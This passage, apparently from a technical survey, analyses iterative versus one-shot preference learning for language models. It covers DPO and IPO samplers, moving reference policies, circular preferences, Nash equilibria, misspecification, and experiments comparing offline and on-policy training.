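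Two rounds are then enough. The designed half of the first batch makes the estimate roughly right for every response, so the first policy's probabilities are within a constant factor of the target's. In the second round, that policy's own responses represent the target well, and the labels improve the estimate where the target puts most of its probability. With R = 1/β, each round needs on the order of

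dR²/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors,

for ε below about 1/d. This ε weights each direction by its variance under π⋆, so the shortfall in J is about βε²/2. In terms of J, the number of labels is therefore of order d/(β × shortfall), which is the fast rate from the previous section, without the factor exp(2/β) from greedy sampling. The GSHF algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, by comparison, needs about d rounds and has to compute a new enhancer in each one.

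The proof also suggests that skipping the second round and using only designed pairs would require at most d² times as many labels. This factor is large, but it does not grow exponentially as β shrinks, as coverage can. The exponential disadvantage of a fixed dataset therefore comes from sampling the responses from π0, and a well-planned dataset could avoid most of it.

Nobody can yet plan such a dataset for a language model, because designing one requires known features and a list of every possible response. Sampling from the current policy is less precise, but it needs only the model.

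### Samplers that speed up training

*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) compares samplers by the number of gradient steps instead of the number of labels. It studies a finite list of responses with a separate parameter for each, rewards between 0 and 1, and exact gradients, as if the learner had unlimited labels. When training draws both responses uniformly from the list, the error in any implied reward difference is at most 0.588^T after T steps. With the paper's mixed sampler, the bound is 0.611^(2^T − 1). After five steps, the bounds are about 0.07 for uniform sampling and 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler. An example with three responses shows that uniform sampling cannot match the mixed sampler's convergence rate in general.

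The difference arises because the logistic curve is flatter for larger reward gaps, so DPO corrects errors on one-sided pairs more slowly. The remedy is to sample each pair in inverse proportion to the slope. For a reward gap of z, the inverse slope is

1/σ′(z) = 2 + exp(z) + exp(−z).

Uniform pairs give the constant 2. The exponentials come from pairs in which the sampler draws one response with probability proportional to exp(r) and the other with probability proportional to exp(−r). DPO then corrects all pairs at the same rate, and with the right step size, each step leaves an error proportional to the square of the previous one. Since r is unknown, Shi and colleagues replace it with the policy's implied reward, β log(π/π0).

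This result concerns computation. With noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error falls to within 14 times the noise level, and reducing the noise takes more labels. Kim and colleagues object that exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response are unrealistic for language models. The theory also treats DPO on pairs from π0 and on-policy DPO as versions of the same uniform sampler, so the difference in convergence rates cannot explain why one would beat the other. To explain that, Shi and colleagues point out that errors lower J most when they occur on responses that the optimal policy and the current policy often give.

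For a language model, *Iterative Preference Learning under a KL Constraint* draws some response pairs entirely from the current policy, π. In the remaining pairs, one response comes from a policy proportional to π^(3/2) π0^(−1/2), which is 1.5 times as far from π0 as π is, and the other comes from a policy proportional to π^(1/2) π0^(1/2), which is half as far. Mixing π's and π0's scores for each token approximates both policies.

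The two-response example shows why this could help. Once the policy has reached the optimum for β = 0.2, one sampler gives the good response 95% of the time and the other gives it 11% of the time. About 85% of their pairs contain both responses, compared with 48% of on-policy pairs. At β = 0.1, 40% of their pairs contain both, compared with 0.9% of on-policy pairs, so these samplers also work when the target has little variety.

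Shi and colleagues tested four samplers over three rounds on two datasets. They used the same reward model to label the data and to measure win rates against the starting model on test prompts. The ranges are standard deviations over three seeds.

| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference model | 73.3% ± 0.5 | 79.0% ± 0.9 |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% ± 0.2 | 83.5% ± 0.9 |
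| Current policy and reference model | 78.7% ± 0.2 | 82.1% ± 1.3 |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% ± 0.8 | 84.4% ± 1.7 |

Most of the improvement over training on the reference model's responses comes from sampling responses from the current policy instead. The mixed sampler adds 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF, but its lead over on-policy sampling on Iterative-Prompt is within the noise. The labels were also less noisy than human labels because training used the reward model's preference probabilities instead of a single winner for each pair.

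### Moving the sampler without moving the reference

A developer can sample from the current policy and still measure the KL penalty from π0. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats the sampling policy and the reference policy as separate choices. An online version of IPO samples responses from the current policy but keeps a fixed reference. Direct Nash optimisation (DNO) and the training methods for the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 sample from the current policy and also use it as the reference.

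Changing the reference changes what training optimises. If each round finds the exact Gibbs policy relative to the previous one, then

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Applying this K times gives

π_K(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(K r(y)/β),

which is the optimum for a KL coefficient of β/K. As K grows, the policy collapses onto the response with the highest reward, even if its advantage is tiny. With the earlier rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 and β = 0.1, the better response's share rises from 52.5% after one round to 73% after ten and 99.3% after fifty. Yet people would prefer it in only 50.2% of comparisons. Kim and colleagues therefore advise against using the previous policy as the reference in on-policy DPO. If a developer has numerical rewards and wants to do so anyway, subtracting β log(π_k/π0) from the reward before each round cancels the accumulated effect.

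*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that iterative DPO with a moving reference gets closer to the optimal policy in every round, but the proof works only if "optimal" means the highest reward without a KL penalty. The optimum of J cannot be the target, because if the first round is exact, it reaches that optimum and the second round moves away from it. The paper seems to reach the opposite conclusion from this section because it uses a different target.

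Collapse may be acceptable if the reward is reliable and one correct answer is enough. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) studies tasks where a program can check each answer, and derives the same coefficient, β/K. It recommends refreshing the reference when the starting model gives some correct answers, but rarely. A developer who fixes the number of rounds in advance also knows which objective the result optimises. Each round shifts the log-odds only 1/K as far as a single round at β/K would.

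*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which concerns models that take images as input, gives another argument for moving the reference. According to the paper, if the preferred response is very rare under a fixed reference, the DPO margin becomes large as the policy learns to give it, and the gradient almost vanishes. But the margin starts at zero however rare the response is, and it grows only as the policy moves away from the reference. The vanishing gradient is how the DPO loss enforces the KL penalty, so a developer who wants the policy to move further could choose a smaller β instead.

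With noisy labels, a moving reference also preserves old mistakes. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that errors from noisy preferences carry over into later rounds and may grow. By the Gibbs formula, if the first round overestimates a reward gap by 0.2 at β = 0.2, the log-odds between the two responses are too high by 1, and that error remains even if every later label is perfect. If the reference is π0 instead, the next fit replaces the faulty estimate.

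One compromise uses a mixture proportional to π_k^α π0^(1−α) as the reference. With exact Gibbs updates and a fixed reward, the policy then converges to the optimum for a KL coefficient of β(1 − α), so α = 0.5 has the same long-run effect as halving β. This calculation does not hold for IPO, because IPO rewards a response for beating the sampler's responses, and the sampler changes every round. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that iterative IPO with such mixtures can oscillate without converging, or collapse, when the current policy determines both the sampler and the reference.

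## When the modelling assumptions fail

Most of the guarantees so far assume that one reward function explains everyone's preferences, that the class of functions or policies the learner fits contains the true one, and that each round of training ends at the exact Gibbs policy. None of these assumptions holds exactly for language models and their labellers. New labels can correct some of the resulting errors, but when preferences are circular, new labels can also prevent the policy from ever converging.

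### Preferences that go in a circle

The proofs need a reward function to combine comparisons of different pairs. If every response has a single score, labels comparing A with B and B with C also give information about how A compares with C. Without such a score, the optimal policy π⋆ is undefined.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a population whose combined preferences are circular although no individual's are. A third of people prefer response B to A, a third prefer A to C, and a third prefer C to B. Each person is indifferent about the other two pairs and picks at random. B then beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each in two thirds of comparisons, so no set of scores for the responses can match all three results.

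Such a loop is called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward function can match the majority's choice on every pair if and only if there is no cycle. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter because it also constrains the win rates. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model requires A to beat C about 69% of the time. A true figure of 55% would violate the model without creating a cycle.

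As Munos and colleagues point out, the best-fitting reward then depends on which policy generated the responses, so it changes from round to round. Suppose the current policy gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. In a large batch of pairs sampled from it, B and C are mostly compared with A, and the fitted rewards are about 0.48 for B, 0 for A and −0.48 for C. If π0 gives all three equally often and β = 0.2, the next policy gives B 91% of the time. In the following batch, C is mostly compared with B and usually preferred, so the policy after that gives C 93% of the time, and the next one favours A again.

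Iterative DPO that fits only the latest batch does not converge, even though each policy beats the one before it. A stronger KL penalty can prevent this, because small departures from an even mixture shrink each round when β is above about 0.4.

### How common cycles are

The clearest measurements concern language models that act as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two judges compare answers to the same instructions from three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular on 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest rate when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were circular on 21% to 23%. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo may have been unable to tell the answers apart. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, averaged over all instructions, contained no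 cycles among 20 models.

The evidence about people is less direct. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites older studies of circular choices and notes that reward models agree with only about 70% of labels. The agreement rate is weak evidence, because even a perfect reward model would agree with only 70% of labels if the better response won 70% of comparisons.

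Liu and colleagues prove that at least one cycle is almost certain when three or more labellers rank many responses, if their rankings follow a standard probabilistic model. But the only cycles may be among responses that the policy would almost never give.

Ye and colleagues also trained a model that reads both responses and predicts the winner directly. Built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it picked the better response in 94.8% of reasoning tests, compared with 87.8% for a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same comparisons. The two models scored within two points of each other in the other three categories. Mathematics and coding answers usually have a clear order, so cycles are unlikely to explain the gap, and the pairwise model probably generalised better.

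Disagreement between labellers creates another problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal hidden groups of labellers with different preferences. Identifying the groups requires rankings of at least three responses.

### A game between two policies

Munos and colleagues drop the reward and work with the preference probabilities themselves. Let P(π, π′) be the probability that a response from π beats one from π′. Two policies play against each other, with

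V(π, π′) = P(π, π′) − β KL(π‖π0) + β KL(π′‖π0).

The first player chooses π to make V as large as possible, and the second chooses π′ to make it as small as possible. V is strictly concave in π and strictly convex in π′, so, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the game has exactly one equilibrium. Both players use the same policy there, and it satisfies

π_E(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(P(y, π_E)/β).

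This is the Gibbs formula with the reward replaced by the probability of beating the policy's own responses. In the circular example, each response beats an even mixture exactly half the time, so if π0 is even, the equilibrium is too. A learned policy's shortfall is how far the best opponent can lower V below one half.

The game's equilibrium differs from the optimum of J even when the Bradley-Terry model holds. In the earlier two-response example at β = 0.2, the optimum of J gives the good response 60% of the time, but the equilibrium gives it only 3%, because a reward gap of 1 raises the probability of winning by just 0.23. Lowering the game's β to about 0.046 would bring the equilibrium to 60%. Ye and colleagues note that a payoff based on the log-odds of winning would remove the difference, since the game would split into two copies of the reward problem.

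Munos and colleagues argue that the game also represents a divided population better. If the group preferring B to A is slightly smaller than the other two, A gets the highest reward, so maximising reward means always giving A, while the equilibrium without a penalty stays close to an even mixture. But this contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. With group sizes of 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8%, an even π0 and β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy gives A only 44% of the time.

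### Learning the equilibrium from labels

Ye and colleagues prove sample guarantees for the KL-regularised game, assuming that the true preference function is one of N candidates. With a fixed dataset, their pessimistic algorithm has a shortfall of order

√(C log(N/δ)/n).

The constant C measures how well the dataset covers the equilibrium policy paired with every possible opponent. With a reward function, the dataset only needs to cover the target policy, but in the game an opponent might win with responses that the dataset lacks. Ye and colleagues doubt that real datasets have this coverage. For example, they considered using Gemma-7B-it's responses to train Gemma-2B-it, and measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the two models.

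The online algorithm for general preferences has the same structure as Xiong and colleagues' GSHF. The main agent plays the equilibrium for the fitted preferences, and an enhancer looks for responses whose outcome against the main agent is most uncertain. After about 2d_E rounds, where d_E is the eluder dimension of the preference class, the main agent from at least one round is within ε of the equilibrium. The algorithm uses on the order of d_E² log N/ε² labels in total, so dropping the reward function does not change the dependence on ε.

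Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling achieves regret of order d_E log(NT) in the same game, with a constant that is exponential in 1/β. Ye and colleagues' result implies only √T. Wu and colleagues also bring the number of offline labels down to order 1/ε. The factor in front, apart from coverage and log N, is

(8/β)(exp(2/β) + (4/β²) exp(8/β)).

This is about 95,000 at β = 1 and about 10^39 at β = 0.1. The simulation of the game, with six responses, used β = 1, so it does not show what happens under a weak penalty.

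The offline result is compatible with Huang and colleagues' proof that covering one policy is not enough under general preferences. The KL penalty keeps every candidate equilibrium, and every best response to one, within a factor of exp(1/β) of π0. A dataset that covers π0 therefore covers all possible opponents, though the coverage bound worsens exponentially in 1/β.

All these guarantees assume that the learner can compute the equilibrium for a given preference function. Munos and colleagues' algorithm for this, Nash-MD, mixes the current policy with π0 at each step and raises the probability of responses that beat the mixture. After T steps, the equilibrium's KL divergence from the latest policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)), so the developer does not have to store past policies. At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes about 80,000 steps, which use the learned preferences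 and no new human labels.

The proof covers policies with a separate parameter for each response. In a summarisation test, Munos and colleagues' best language-model version beat an RLHF baseline in 60% of comparisons, with PaLM 2 as the judge. They do not claim this shows that the game is better, because the two methods used different learned models and neither was carefully tuned.

### When the truth lies outside the fitted class

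Ye, Wu and their colleagues still assume that the true preference function is among the candidates. The reward-based proofs make the same assumption about the true reward, often taking it to be linear in known features. When the assumption holds, the maximum-likelihood fit approaches the truth as labels accumulate, and the uncertainty width bounds the remaining error. If the truth is not among the candidates, more labels still shrink the width to zero, but some of the error remains. The learner's confidence bounds are then wrong, and pessimism no longer protects it.

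A language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompts and responses, so this is the normal case. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO finds instead. Given unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, it minimises

Σ n(y, y′) KL(true win probability‖implied win probability),

where n(y, y′) is the number of comparisons between y and y′. If a policy in the class fits every pair, these counts do not matter. Otherwise they determine which errors DPO accepts.

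Gopalan and colleagues show the effect with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The starting model gives each with probability 1/3. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Making the first response more likely relative to the third therefore makes the second, best response less likely.

If almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ. The best response then becomes less likely than it was at the start, even though every label came from the true reward and π0 covers all three responses.

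| Policy | Probability of the best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all pairs between the first and third responses | 9% | 1.85 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all pairs | 48% | 2.17 |
| On-policy DPO after many rounds | 63% | 2.36 |
| Best policy in the class for J | 66% | 2.42 |

Iteration helps here because it changes the pair counts. With large batches and π0 as the reference, the probability of the best response rises from 48% after the first round to 55%, 59% and eventually 63%. Even if training starts from the policy that gives the best response only 9% of the time, one new batch raises this to about 33%, and later rounds lead to the same 63%. But on-policy DPO never reaches 66%, even with more labels, because it still fits the labels as closely as it can instead of maximising J.

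The example does not prove that iteration always helps. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) covers a more general case, in which the reward and policy classes correspond to each other but do not contain the true reward or the optimal policy. Two-stage RLHF and offline DPO then perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both.

The comparison changes if only the reward class is wrong. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* studies a reward that is not linear in the features but whose regularised optimum is still in the policy class. Two-stage RLHF then keeps a constant extra error no matter how large the dataset is, while DPO's error shrinks with a suitable choice of β. A developer who does not know which class is wrong cannot tell from these results which method is safer.

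Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to the DPO loss that can account for part of the reward. They restrict these variables to changes in reward that would not alter the direction of a small RLHF update. In the three-response example, the added variables can account for the comparisons with the third response, so fitting those comparisons need not move θ the wrong way, however many times each pair is compared. They report that AuxDPO consistently beat DPO on held-out human preferences. Their analysis is local, so it is accurate only when β is large enough to keep the policy near π0.

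*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) allows an unknown curve in place of the Bradley-Terry model's logistic one, but its theorems still require the optimal policy to be in the policy class. If it is not, several different policies may fit the preferences equally well, and the best-fitting policy may not be the closest to the optimum.

### When training stops short of the Gibbs policy

The proofs also assume that each round ends at π̂, the exact Gibbs policy for the fitted reward. If a round ends at another policy π̃, the shortfall formula from the offline analysis gains a term, β KL(π̃‖π̂), and the learned-policy error becomes an average over π̃'s responses. Pessimism still controls that error because it works for any policy. The new term is harder to check, since computing it requires the sum Z over all possible responses.

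Early stopping has much the same effect as a larger β. In the two-response example at β = 0.2, training should raise the log-odds of the good response by 5. If the developer stops halfway through that increase, the policy gives the good response 11% of the time, which is exactly the optimum for β = 0.4. With more than two responses the match is only approximate, because the policy learns some comparisons faster than others.

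A small learning rate has the same effect if the number of steps is fixed, and the problem is worse when β is small. Halving β doubles the distance the log-odds must move and halves the DPO gradient at any given fraction of that distance. Plain gradient descent therefore needs four times as many steps to get equally close to the optimum. Optimisers that rescale the gradient, such as Adam, should need about twice as many. The measured KL divergence is therefore a better guide to how far the policy moved than the reported β, which may be a poor one.

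Running DPO to convergence on a finite dataset can give a worse policy than stopping early. If a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin between winner and loser grows, so a flexible enough policy drives the loser's probability toward zero at any β. Theorems rule this out by limiting the size of the parameters or the number of candidate policies. In practice, early stopping often prevents it. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation test, more passes over the data made DPO steadily worse.

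DPO can also lower the probability of the responses people preferred, because its loss depends only on the difference between the winner's and the loser's log-ratios. Suppose both responses start at 10%, and training moves the winner to 5% and the loser to 1%. At β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, although the winner is now half as likely. The 14 percentage points that the two responses lost go to responses outside the pair.

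A single gradient step can lower the winner's probability along with the loser's because the two responses share many of the model's parameters. Gopalan and colleagues cite experiments by Tajwar and colleagues in which the winner's probability fell, and use the three-response example to show that even exactly minimising the DPO loss can lower it.

A falling probability is not always a mistake, however. The Gibbs policy itself lowers the probability of every response whose reward is below β log Z, including the winner of a comparison between two poor answers. It matters which responses gain that probability. A fixed dataset may never include labels for them, but if the developer samples the next batch from the actual policy, they appear in it and people can judge them.

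Practical implementations sometimes change the objective as well. Ye and colleagues found that the original IPO usually failed to converge on a 7-billion-parameter model, so they replaced the log-likelihood of each response with its average per token, a change their theorems do not cover. They also chose the KL coefficient by comparing test results. In offline tests, a coefficient of 0.1 gave an 87.9% win rate against the starting model, while a coefficient of 1 gave 71.0%.

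Some theoretical results account for gradual optimisation. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* proves that, for log-linear policies, suitable gradient methods approach the solution exponentially fast in both RLHF and DPO. Neither this result nor Nash-MD's convergence proof extends to a neural network with shared parameters.

### Prompts and the choice of round

The guarantees also hold on average over prompts from a fixed distribution. If no prompt is more than K times as common in deployment as in training, the shortfall in J can grow by at most a factor of K. For example, the shortfall on a topic that makes up 1% of training prompts and 20% of users' requests can count 20 times as much in the average. In a conversation, the prompt includes the model's own earlier answers, so the distribution also changes whenever the policy does.

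Several theorems guarantee only that some round produces a good policy, so the developer has to find that round using validation data. Ye and colleagues set aside 1,000 prompts for this. With one comparison per prompt, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 1.6 percentage points, so small differences between rounds are hard to detect. If preferences are circular, there may be no round that beats all the others. The shortfall in the game depends on the best possible opponent, which may not be among the few earlier policies used for testing.

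| Assumption | Role in the proofs | Evidence | Available repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward explains all preferences | Combines comparisons of different pairs and defines π⋆ | Xu and colleagues found cycles in LLM judges; evidence about people is less direct | The KL-regularised game, with very large constants at small β |
| The fitted class contains the truth | Makes the remaining error shrink as labels accumulate | Models have far fewer parameters than prompt-response combinations | AuxDPO near π0; on-policy data can help but may leave an error |
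| Each round finds the exact Gibbs policy | Gives the shortfall formula and the sampling policy | More passes lowered DPO's win rate; preferred responses can become less likely | Measuring the KL divergence and labelling the actual policy's responses; convergence proofs only for simple policies |
| Prompts come from a fixed distribution | Lets training prompts represent later use | Conversations change with the policy | New prompts from current use; a bound that grows with K |
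| The developer can identify the best round | Turns a guarantee for some round into a usable policy | 1,000 comparisons give a standard error of 1.6 points | A larger validation set and, for circular preferences, varied opponents |

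## Experiments comparing one-shot and iterative training

A direct test of the theorems' results about labels would compare two learners given the same number of labels, where only one learner collects some of its labels on responses from its improved model. Few published comparisons are this well controlled. The iterative learner often also gets more labels or a better labeller, and either could raise its score even if iteration didn't help. Other experiments change only the source of the responses and add no new human labels. In most of these, a reward model replaces human labellers.

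### Equal label budgets

Xiong and colleagues published the earliest of these tests alongside their theory, in 2023 and 2024. They used Open-LLaMA-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, and prompts from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of conversations. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on that dataset's preferred answers and used it to generate two new responses to each prompt. UltraRM-13B, the gold reward model, then chose the better response in each pair. After filtering, 77,000 pairs remained.

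Offline DPO trained on all 77,000 pairs. The hybrid learner used the same number in total, starting with 25,000 of them and later obtaining 52,000 new labels. It ran for three rounds. The first was ordinary DPO on the old pairs, and the second and third added the new labels. In those two rounds, the latest model wrote one response in each new pair and the initial model wrote the other. Each round restarted training from the initial model on all the pairs collected so far, with β = 0.1.

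This is GSHF with the reference policy as the enhancer, a version for which Xiong and colleagues did not prove that new labels help.

| Method | Gold reward, HH-RLHF prompts | Gold reward, UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the preferred responses | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Hybrid, three rounds | 2.67 | 2.46 |

The hybrid won 67% of comparisons with offline DPO, based on the gold model's scores. Its lead was larger on prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset neither learner had trained on.

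Gold reward does not include the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, an extra 5.2 in KL divergence from π0 would cancel the hybrid's 0.52 lead in reward when computing J. Xiong and colleagues therefore plotted reward against KL, and each round had a better trade-off than the one before. The final hybrid also had a better trade-off than offline DPO, so its higher reward did not come merely from moving further from π0.

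Xiong and colleagues helped the one-shot learner, DPO, by using the gold reward model to choose its checkpoint, although a real developer would have no such model. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was usually not the one with the highest gold reward, which tended to come after two or three passes over the data.

Reward models tend to favour long answers, so length may explain part of the hybrid's lead, but probably not most of it. The hybrid's average output length grew from 161 in the first round to 243 in the second and 263 in the third. The final average was only 9% above offline DPO's 241. DPO with rejection sampling, another method in the same test, averaged 275 but had a reward of only 2.25.

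The gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results. This works for testing how efficiently each method learns the gold model's preferences, but not for testing whether anyone else would prefer the answers. As an outside check, GPT-4 compared the two models on 100 prompts. The hybrid won 42, lost 13 and tied 45. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate was 65%, with a plausible range of about 58% to 71%. This is enough to establish that GPT-4 preferred the hybrid, but the size of the difference remains uncertain.

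The result is good evidence that, with 77,000 simulated labels, collecting two thirds of them later produced a better model. It does not show how many fewer labels iterative training needs, because the comparison tested offline DPO at only one dataset size. If doubling the offline dataset raised the reward by 0.25, offline DPO would need about two doublings, or some 300,000 labels, to match the hybrid. If each doubling added 0.5, about 150,000 labels would be enough. Training offline DPO on several dataset sizes would show how many labels it needs to match the hybrid.

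Human labels would also be noisier. Xiong and colleagues put agreement between people at about 70%. If each person departs from the majority view independently, about 18% of individual labels go against it. This noise would affect both learners, and it is hard to predict which one it would harm more.

### Fresh responses without new human labels

The hybrid method adds new labels and new responses at the same time. Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that the responses matter a great deal, because a multi-step form of rejection sampling reached a reward of 2.59 without new gold labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of the responses more directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*.

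Researchers at Google DeepMind compared offline and online training using T5 models and four public preference datasets. Two datasets came from Anthropic and covered helpfulness and harmlessness, one contained summaries, and one contained users' side-by-side comparisons of chatbots. For offline training, they trained the policy directly on the recorded pairs. For online training, they first used the same pairs to train a preference model, which then judged new responses that the policy generated during training. Both methods used the IPO loss.

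The two arms thus had the same labels from the original datasets, so both are offline by Xiong and colleagues' definition. Tang and colleagues point out that sharing these labels makes an online advantage less obvious than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the online learner usually receives the true reward.

"Iterative Preference Learning under a KL Constraint: Theory and Tests of Online RLHF" compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. It used a separate "golden" preference model to measure each policy's win rate against a fixed competitor. With both one-shot and iterative (online) training, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell, as the policy over-optimised an imperfect training signal. On all four datasets, iterative training generally had a higher win rate at a given KL and reached a higher peak. Its lead at the peak was larger for summaries and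 helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

The offline curves pooled results from a search over many hyperparameter settings, while the online method used one setting without extensive tuning. Poor tuning of the offline method is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between them. However, the online method also trained a preference model and generated responses throughout, and Tang and colleagues did not try to match the computation used by the two methods.

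They then tested several explanations for the gap, including that online training produces more diverse responses than the fixed dataset contains, and that the dataset's responses are too poor. Neither explained the gap convincingly. The gap also persisted with larger policies and with a loss that does not contrast preferred responses with rejected ones.

Their most informative result is that the offline policies, judged by their log-ratios, classified recorded pairs more accurately than the online ones but wrote worse responses. Across the experiments, classification accuracy and response quality had little correlation. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' three-response example, where small errors on the recorded responses let probability shift to a response outside the dataset. A developer who monitors only accuracy on held-out pairs could therefore choose a model that writes worse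 responses.

The finding about diversity does not necessarily contradict the coverage theory of Kim and colleagues, because the two use different ideas of coverage. Tang and colleagues asked whether a wider range of responses explains the gap. In Kim and colleagues' theorem, a batch is useful if its responses vary in the ways that the target policy's responses do, and a diverse dataset can still lack that kind of variation. Even so, the finding is a reason not to attribute the whole benefit to statistics. Part of the gap may come from how gradient training behaves on responses that the policy no longer produces, which the theorems leave out.

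Offline training did improve when the fixed dataset contained responses close to those of the starting policy. Tang and colleagues compare this to the first stage of an online algorithm. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit of online training in a single round by labelling the starting model's own responses instead of reusing a public dataset from other models. For the same reason, comparing iterative training with a one-shot baseline trained on other models' responses will exaggerate what later rounds contribute. Xiong and colleagues' 3B experiment largely avoids this problem because its offline responses came from a model closely related to the starting model.

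Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they used only open datasets and did not test state-of-the-art models. Their experiment shows that sampling from the current policy can extract more from a given set of labels, but it does not measure what a second round of human labelling would add.

### More labels in the iterative arm

In January 2026, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* reported experiments on on-policy DPO, the algorithm its theorem describes. Kim and colleagues cite eight earlier papers, including one by Tajwar and colleagues, for the claim that on-policy preference learning outperforms offline training. Their own experiments were meant to check such results under tighter control.

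The smaller experiment used the summarisation dataset TL;DR and a Pythia model with just over a billion parameters. A reward model with 6.9 billion parameters labelled the pairs of summaries. On-policy DPO ran for five rounds, each with two new summaries per prompt. Off-policy DPO made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Kim and colleagues used β = 0.1 for both and averaged the results over five runs.

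On-policy DPO kept improving and ended well ahead of off-policy DPO, both in reward model score and in win rate against the starting model as judged by GPT-5-mini. Off-policy DPO levelled off early and got worse after its first pass. Because the starting model generated the first batch, the off-policy baseline doesn't have the mismatch that Tang and colleagues identified.

But the on-policy arm received five times as many labelled pairs as the other arm, although both trained for about the same number of steps. Some of its advantage probably comes from not repeating the same pairs as often, since extra passes also made DPO worse in Huang and colleagues' test on TL;DR.

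The comparison lacks a control in which a learner gets five fresh batches from the starting model. This learner would need no more labels than on-policy DPO, and Kim and colleagues' theory predicts that it should keep improving, but more slowly. The sampler test by Shi and colleagues comes closer to this control, and training on pairs from the current policy still worked better. This suggests that the source of the responses matters even when a learner does not have to reuse a single batch.

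The larger experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with prompts from UltraFeedback and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. Kim and colleagues evaluated the results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a GPT-4 model judges each answer against one from GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled score corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| DPO training | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate |
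|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Off-policy, three passes | 41.3% | 41.2% |
| On-policy, one round | 39.8% | 37.6% |
| On-policy, two rounds | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| On-policy, three rounds | 45.4% | 43.5% |

One-shot training achieved about 70% of the total length-controlled improvement with a third of the labels. Repeated passes over fixed data did not ruin the off-policy model, which finished 1.4 points above the first on-policy round after three passes. Further on-policy rounds helped more, with two more batches of labels raising the score by 5.6 points.

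These differences are not much larger than the benchmark's noise. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 43% is up to 1.7 percentage points. The final gap between the two methods is 4.2 points with length control and 2.4 without, so the experiment is evidence that the extra rounds help, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much. The two methods scored nearly the same on tests of other capabilities, with on-policy DPO slightly ahead on grade-school mathematics and slightly behind on science questions and on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions.

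The same experiment also shows how much the choice of offline baseline matters. Kim and colleagues repeated it with two methods that use the reward model's scores instead of a single winner per pair. Preference distillation fits the policy to predicted win probabilities, and REBEL fits it to differences in reward.

| Method | Fixed data | New data each round | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, three passes or rounds | 41.3% | 45.4% | 4.2 points |
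| Preference distillation, three passes or rounds | 36.5% | 44.0% | 7.5 points |
| REBEL, five passes or rounds | 33.9% | 42.9% | 9.1 points |

The three methods finished within about 2.5 points of one another with new data, but more than 7 points apart on fixed data. A researcher could report twice as large a gain from new data with REBEL as with DPO, mostly because the offline version of REBEL is weaker.

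REBEL also tests moving the reference policy every round, which in theory weakens the KL penalty until the policy collapses. Its score peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. The score of a version that subtracts part of the accumulated change from the reward kept rising, to 44.1%. Kim and colleagues treat this as confirmation of their prediction. The scores moved in the predicted direction, but a fall of 0.9 points is within the noise. The KL coefficient also changed between rounds, so the REBEL runs do not isolate the effect of the reference.

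### Comparisons of complete recipes

Other experiments, including Xiong and colleagues' larger one, compare whole training recipes that differ in so many ways that the final scores don't isolate the effect of iteration. Xiong and colleagues started with Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, and used UltraFeedback prompts with UltraRM-13B as the labeller. They used best-of-8 sampling instead of computing the enhancer from their theorem.

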